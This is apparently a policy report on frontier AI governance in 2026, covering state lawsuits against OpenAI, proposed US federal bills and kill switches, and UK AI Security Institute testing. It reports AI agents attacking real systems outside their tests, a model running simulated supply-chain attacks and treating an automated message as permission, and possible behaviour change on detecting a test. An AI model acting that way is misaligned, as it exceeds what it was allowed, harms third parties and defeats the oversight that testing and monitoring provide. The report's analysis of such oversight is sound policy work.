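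The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a judge can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew. For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to persuade the court that a danger of future attacks already interferes with public rights, even though the known damage from this attack was limited. He has good evidence that OpenAI should have anticipated trouble. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's report dates the behaviour behind it to May.

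OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards. Other developers do have similar problems. Walker and Lotz cite an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm. Pusateri's complaint does not excuse OpenAI if the company misled the public, but it is a fair objection to relying on a lawsuit, which can bind only the companies it names.

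Florida's complaint is broader, with ten claims by PPC Land's (2026) count, most of them about ChatGPT's design and marketing. The Florida Attorney General brings them under a power to enforce consumer-protection law and common law in the public interest, so no injured customer has to sue. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, finding no federal jurisdiction and rejecting the argument that federal law displaced the state's claims so completely that they became federal ones (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law defeats particular claims.

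Uthmeier's motion cites the break-in, the Medicare intrusion and the attempts on American government sites. It also argues against OpenAI by quoting the company's own calls for caution. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion as saying that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Pusateri answered that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry. Florida's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can support a rule that would bind every developer without agreeing to an order that stops only itself.

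### Lawsuits in place of oversight

General laws have a clear advantage over the frontier statutes because they can apply even if legislators did not foresee the incident. A ban on deceiving the public can apply to almost any false promise about safety. A court also hears both sides and gives reasons, which the Commerce Department did not do in June. If a judge can take away the profits from a reckless experiment, developers have a financial reason to run safer ones.

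How strong that reason is depends on how the Californian court would calculate the penalties, which nobody can know in advance. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled Californians, the penalties would reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. A range that wide gives a developer little help in deciding how much to spend on containing its agents.

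Lawsuits can also discourage the openness that safety depends on. Bonta uses OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring as evidence against it, and Uthmeier's motion relies on incidents that the company itself described. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should promise and publish less. A reporting duty reduces this problem because developers can then be penalized for not reporting, and legislators can limit how prosecutors use the reports.

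Lawsuits also take time. California filed four months after the break-in, which is quick for a case this complex, but OpenAI kept training and releasing models in the meantime. Late compensation may be enough for unauthorised access to five datasets, but it would be of little use after an attack that killed thousands of people, when the damages could exceed everything the company owned.

Florida is trying to avoid the delay by asking a judge to act before the next incident. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need independent guardrails before it could develop a new model, which is close to a licensing requirement. The judge would have to decide what those guardrails are and whether they work, without the technical staff of a body like CAISI. Google and Anthropic, which are not defendants, could continue as before.

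## Bills for a federal regulator in Congress

Florida has asked a judge to decide what guardrails OpenAI needs before it develops another model. Several proposals in Congress would give such decisions to a federal body with technical staff and would cover every large developer. None had become law by early December 2026. Most sponsors agree that someone should check frontier models, but they disagree about who may stop a release, how much proof that should require and whether state laws should remain in force.

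### The main proposals

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote two of the bills. His Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July, would require developers to register each frontier model and give the NSA its weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. In September he proposed a shorter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline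 is longer than California's, which is 15 days, and New York's, which is three.

The leading House bill is bipartisan. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the new text cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether AI auditors are still independent of the companies they audit.

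In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes what is almost certainly their draft. That draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a separate framework on 7 October, which is a list of principles rather than a bill. Under the framework, NIST's standards would have to address loss of human control and agents that escape their test environments, for example, and open-weight models would get their own standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

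Members of Congress have proposed two separate AI "kill switch" bills. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the Senate bill, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls the AI Emergency Button Act. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

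In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed compulsory federal testing. His bill would have the Energy Department run the tests, according to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft until Politico published it on 16 October. The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would also pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

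| Proposal | What it covers | Who would test or supervise | Who could stop a model, and on what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, July) | Models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or health | NSA, using tests from a new board at NIST | Nobody on the strength of a test result |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, September) | Frontier developers | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The board's standards would be enforceable |
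| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Frontier developers, with a register of large ones | Outside auditors | Officials could act only on large events |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | Federal government | Federal government, if it finds a model unsafe |
| Cantwell's framework | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | NIST sets standards; government and independent experts test | No release until an independent audit shows that the model meets the standards |
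| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | AI companies | Companies maintain a kill switch | A kill switch for AI that goes rogue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year | Homeland Security; companies report serious incidents | The Secretary of Homeland Security, over catastrophic harm |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, 2025) | The most powerful AI systems | Energy Department | Taking part in the tests would be compulsory |
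| Anthropic's draft | Risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The Commerce Department, by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Illegal from the start |

### What it would take to stop a release

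Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. Warner's September bill would give the AI Safety Board access to it by 15 January, and his July bill would give the NSA the weights by 8 February. Suppose also that on Friday 26 February government testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations.

The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the July bill would let a developer release a model before the NSA finished testing it, and that the bill has no process for settling disputes about the results. The bill would still give the government much better information than the voluntary system does, because the NSA would have the weights and the software needed to run the model whether or not the developer agreed. But the company would decide whether to release the model, as it does under CAISI's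 agreements.

Cantwell's framework would bar the developer from releasing the model until an independent auditor confirmed that it met federal standards. Anthropic's draft would instead give the Commerce Department the weekend to persuade a judge. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says that the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model.

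The burden of proof may matter more than the choice of agency. When the evidence is unclear, a model stays off the market under Cantwell's rule but can be released under Anthropic's. The evidence will often be unclear, because there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is. On the public evidence, the Commerce Department would probably have lost under Anthropic's test in June, which would have been the right result if Anthropic's account was accurate. But a judge applying the same test might also refuse to stop a model whose dangers testers had only begun to understand.

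A court test would also restrain officials only if Congress narrowed the export-control power at the same time.

The House's kill switch bill is meant for emergencies after a model's release, but accounts differ on what would trigger it. Lieu's office describes an order against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes one that applies when a deployed model causes such harm, which could mean waiting until people have been harmed. On either reading, the switch would not work on copies of an open-weight model or stolen copies of any model.

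Sponsors also have to decide which models to cover. Warner's July bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than its computing power, as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition would cover dangerous models that fall below a computing threshold, but it would leave some developers unsure whether they had to register a model before release.

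The proposed penalties vary widely. Warner's July bill sets a minimum of $100,000 for each day that a non-compliant model stays available, so releasing a model three weeks early would cost at least $2.1 million. A leading developer could accept that cost to beat a rival to market. Hawley's minimum is $1 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House kill switch bill sets a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, which at the maximum rate would take a year's revenue from the smallest company it covers in 25 days.

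### The price of overriding state law

Preemption is the hardest point to settle because each party expects the other to concede it. The June House draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, it would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. The California, New York and Illinois statutes mostly cover those three subjects. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, and Anthropic's would do so in part, though the company said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

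In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Cato Institute takes the opposite view of Cantwell's framework, arguing in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws.

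A compromise between these positions is possible. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts narrow preemption in return for a strong federal framework. Congress could easily replace the three state laws with something stricter. The main loss would be the states' freedom to go further later, as Newsom now wants to do in California.

### A regulator modelled on FINRA

A different plan would have a private, industry-funded body do the testing. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal and that Treasury Secretary Bessent was involved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes both proposals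 and examines their weak points.

FINRA is a private organisation with powers close to those of a government regulator. Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to it. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, sets the exams brokers must pass, and can fine, suspend or expel those who break the rules. Members' fees pay for most of this. The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its punishments, and a firm that still objects can go to court.

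Hassabis would keep the industry funding and the government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States. Making it mandatory would need a statute, because FINRA's power comes from a law that requires firms to join.

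A private body could recruit experts more easily than a federal agency because it could pay salaries closer to those at OpenAI or Google. It could also change its tests without waiting for Congress, and developers, rather than taxpayers, would pay for checking their products.

But the comparison with stockbrokers is weak in some important ways. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget. If five frontier developers shared the costs of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its income, and the body would have reason to avoid offending any of them. FINRA inspectors mostly check whether a broker followed a rule, whereas AI testers have to judge what a new model might do when other people use it. And no FINRA inspection has produced a finding that was itself a national security secret, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes. A body with early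 access to every frontier model would be a prime target for foreign spies.

The obvious danger is capture by the industry. The article compares the plan to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. This helps less than it seems to, because public representatives can have their own conflicts of interest, which change over time. Few people can test frontier models, so many candidates for those seats would have worked for a developer or hope to.

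The paper's main remedy is to divide the work. People funded entirely from outside the industry would define what counts as safe, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and a separate body would carry out the evaluations. This would address the most serious conflict of interest, because no company's money would affect the standard it had to meet. It would not guarantee testers access to models, which developers now grant one release at a time.

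ARI doubts that private testing can come first, because it sees no independent market for AI assurance yet. It argues that the government must do the checking until one develops and must always be able to step in when private checkers fail. Courts might also require some government involvement. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot use that power alone. An AI body that blocked models without government review would invite the same challenge. The September accord avoided the problem by letting each company hire its own auditor, which protects the public even less than FINRA's model would.

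### Why nothing has passed

In September two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which skips committee work and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects.

Kennedy went first, on 16 September, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, stopped him. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Paul thought it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate how regulation should work. Kennedy blamed his own party, telling Fox News, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything".

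On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked for consent to his AI Safety Board bill. Cruz objected, saying the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" while the United States was racing China.

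Cruz and Paul had a point about procedure. A law this important should have hearings and amendments, but Warner's bill had had neither when he brought it to the floor, and it did not yet have a number. Cruz's worry about the Commerce Department is also reasonable, since the department took two models offline in June without publishing its evidence. But senators who want a slower process need Cruz's help, because he runs the committee that handles these bills. Hawley's testing bill went to that committee on the day he introduced it in 2025, and Legisletter lists no later action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

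Cruz's own talks had stalled as well. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. The parties were closer on substance than this suggests, because Cruz was negotiating over a draft that reportedly included a power to block unsafe models, which is stronger than anything in Warner's July bill. They had not settled who would hold that power or how the bill would affect the states.

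Republican leaders gave Congress little reason to hurry. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump's opposition to regulation as a central obstacle. After the White House meeting on 29 September, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. A Republican who backed a strict bill would have been opposing the president, the Speaker and a large industry five weeks before an election.

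### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Until then Republicans run a lame-duck session, in which Cruz had said his committee might act. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The biggest change may be on the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair. Her framework could then become the starting point for a bill, and she could schedule the hearings Paul said he wanted. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork. Some Democrats want to go further. Casar has called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, a narrower aim than banning superintelligence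 and one that might win support more easily.

Even with a majority, Democrats will probably need Republicans such as Hawley, who supports compulsory testing before release, to pass a strict law, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders after the election that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails. Democrats can offer him preemption of state AI laws, which his administration has spent a year trying to get rid of. Safety groups would accept preemption only in exchange for a federal regulator with real power.

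Democrats will be able to investigate without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Committees could demand the framework that the White House kept private in August, OpenAI's records of undisclosed incidents, and the analysis behind the June order against Anthropic.

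## The United Kingdom: expert testing without legal powers

Several bills in Congress would make developers hand over new models for government testing. AISI, a British government institute, already runs such tests, but only on models that developers choose to share. Although it has found serious problems in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it cannot delay or block a release.

### How AISI tests a model

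AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023, and Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the latest Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. The office did not give AISI's share of either sum.

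Recruiting specialists is harder than securing funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has recruited top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. They also credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the open-source testing software AISI built.

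A pre-release test begins when a developer agrees to share a model. For its hacking tests, AISI turns off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, as CAISI often does. Staff then run the model through many scenarios, count how often it does something dangerous and compare the results with those of earlier models.

One example is the AI Security Institute (AISI) test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026. In the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, agents told only to complete a cybersecurity test had attacked real targets outside it. AISI wanted to know whether the new model would do the same. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that its testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system.

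GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), AISI then used the ten scenarios most likely to set off an attack to test a plainer instruction that anything not listed was off limits, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the message.

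The 29.2% figure does not measure the danger to the public, because customers get the model with its filters on. AISI also warned that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it had detected the simulation. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because both models faced simulated tests, although a more capable model may also be better at recognising them. The results also suggest that clearer instructions are an easy way for anyone running such agents to prevent most attacks, but that operators cannot rely on them alone.

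OpenAI knew about at least some of AISI's work when it prepared the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. But OpenAI could decide for itself whether anything AISI found justified a delay.

AISI's results also show how quickly models are improving at hacking. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network so far. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network in which the designers had planted no way to break in, so the models had to find one themselves. Again the safeguards were off. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone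 had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Task length nearly triples in a year at the slower rate and grows more than fivefold at the faster one.

Testing can cause incidents. In August, AISI disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A government that demands more tests therefore needs secure places to run them. The fully simulated scenarios used in September were one way to reduce the risk.

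### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before. Stan writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

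A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and the developers are "American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, and had also tested GPT-6 Astra before release. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless American officials had always had access first and British officials had not objected.

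The practical reason deserves some weight, because a model that can find flaws in government networks threatens any country that has not yet fixed them, and any government would like to secure its own networks first. But Britain has the same interest. While AISI waited, it could not check what the new models might do to British hospitals or banks, and it had no right to see the American results.

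Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. OpenAI declined to comment.

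On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. According to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". He did not explain why the administration had changed its position.

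Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

Britain had depended on the developers' goodwill, and in September it learned that it also depended on the US government. No one had broken a promise that a British court could enforce, so ministers could only appeal to the US administration, which had many other dealings with Britain. American officials can now be confident that both companies will at least consider a request to exclude AISI, and British officials know this.

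A British law requiring access would have helped in some circumstances, because it would have given a developer a good reason to refuse the White House's request. But the administration could then have issued an export-control order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, and no British statute can release an American company from American law. A law that set conditions for selling AI in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was not offering the model to British customers.

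### The bill promised in 2024

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, included an intention to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a more independent body, but the government never introduced the legislation.

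Members of the House of Lords were still asking about legislation in June 2026. In a debate that month, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked ministers for their view of the case for an AI bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Hugging Face break-in in July increased the pressure. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is drawn from both houses, called for a new AI law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but none coordinates the overall response. The committee also complained that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which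 are often less able to prevent harm. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth".

Narayan was not persuaded, and said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the electricity and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

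John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The argument also doesn't cover the models that most concern Britain, because companies train them abroad. British copyright law would do little about such a model, even if it attacked a computer in the United Kingdom. The picture agency Getty Images, for example, dropped the training claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

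The minister was more cautious in writing. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, another committee chair, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The ten gaps

Byrne's committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, began its own inquiry on 13 October. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind straight afterwards. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

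The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each.

| Gap | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|
| Harms and thresholds | A definition of acceptable harm and of how much risk is too much |
| Model access | A statutory power to examine models |
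| Verification | Independent checks on developers' safety claims |
| Internal use | Sufficient controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release |
| Evidence before release | Proof of safety before a model goes on the market |
| Incident reporting | A compulsory duty to report |
| Power to stop | Powers to restrict or halt deployment |
| Irreversible release | Sufficient safeguards for models that nobody can recall, such as open-weight ones |
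| Liability and redress | Adequate ways to hold companies responsible and help the people they harm |
| Whistleblowers | Sufficient protection for staff who raise the alarm |

The first gap affects all the others. AISI could report that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, but no British rule sets a maximum acceptable rate. OpenAI could treat the result as a reason to improve the filters, and a minister who wanted to delay the launch over it would have had no official standard to cite.

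The committee complains that cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to a new model before release, as events in September had just shown. It also worries that if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer currently decides whether to stop it. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, to make the final decision about which risks society should accept.

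Parliament would need to fill both gaps together. A right of access alone would guarantee AISI good information, but nobody would have the power to act on it. Ministers who had only a power to stop a model might have to rely on a competitor's claims about it without having examined it themselves, much as the Commerce Department did in June.

The committee did not think that any one law would be enough. It named five approaches that may have to work together:

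- targeted laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm would probably be the most useful of these against unforeseen dangers, because Parliament would not have to list them in advance. But a court or regulator would have to decide what prevention required, and the developer would know far more about the model. The committee also conceded that American and Chinese developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, which is presumably why an inquiry into domestic law also asked for evidence on a global convention.

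### The government's answer

The government announced its own measures on 12 October, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that it would also push for international regulation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects had used AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible flaws in government systems, and ministers would extend the pilots. Officials would also plan for serious AI-agent incidents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also advised developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to stop them.

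The most readily available legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face heavier fines for poor security. In October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill to cover AI that escapes human oversight, and look at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses.

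The bill, as the Prime Minister's Office describes it, mostly places duties on the organisations that AI might attack. If an agent that a developer was testing in California broke into a British water company, the water company would have to report the attack within a day if it was serious. The provisions announced so far would not require the developer to report it, even though the developer might know sooner and could see what its agent had done. Britain could be left waiting for news from the developer, as Australia was after the Medicare intrusion.

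In late November a cyberattack forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The government promised to amend the bill, but the amendment would only commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global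 action* (2026), they added that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. AISI has no legal powers, yet within about a day it had changed what the prime minister said in public, which is more influence than many regulators have. That influence came from its reputation and its knowledge of unreleased models, and both could suffer if developers stopped cooperating.

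Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of the hearing. Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement:

- **Control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers should share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts should check how developers manage the risks, possibly while working inside the companies.
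- **AI for good:** the public should get the benefits, and powerful models should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries.

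Byrne welcomed the principles as close to his committee's own. They cover verification and incident reporting, and to some extent the control of models inside companies. But Burnham left out liability and whistleblowers, and he did not propose a British power to demand a model or stop its release. His principles could still lead to such powers, since a government cannot guarantee independent checks if developers can refuse them.

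The timetable is also a problem, because G20 leaders are not due to meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. Any agreement would need the consent of Trump, who still opposed robust regulation, and of China, whose companies make many of the open-weight models that the Commons committee worries about.

### Trust or compulsion

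AISI gets help from developers that would be hard to compel by law. A law could force OpenAI to hand over a model, but it could hardly make OpenAI's engineers volunteer that the model had behaved oddly in training, or suggest which tests to run. A developer's lawyers would probably tell staff to answer a regulator's questions and say nothing more. Because AISI cannot punish anyone, companies risk less by being frank with it. They also benefit from the testing, since customers give more weight to a government laboratory's tests than to a developer's own.

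British demands could also push developers away. The United Kingdom is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a company could release a model there late or not at all. British firms would then lose a useful product, and AISI might lose its current early access to models. The dispute in September ended within weeks, perhaps because neither side had a legal position to defend.

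But voluntary access lets a developer decide what outsiders learn. At the hearing on 30 November, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would go along with the new principles. Burnham answered that he had been talking to them directly and that some were worried themselves and wanted governments to intervene. If so, those developers have less reason to object to a law.

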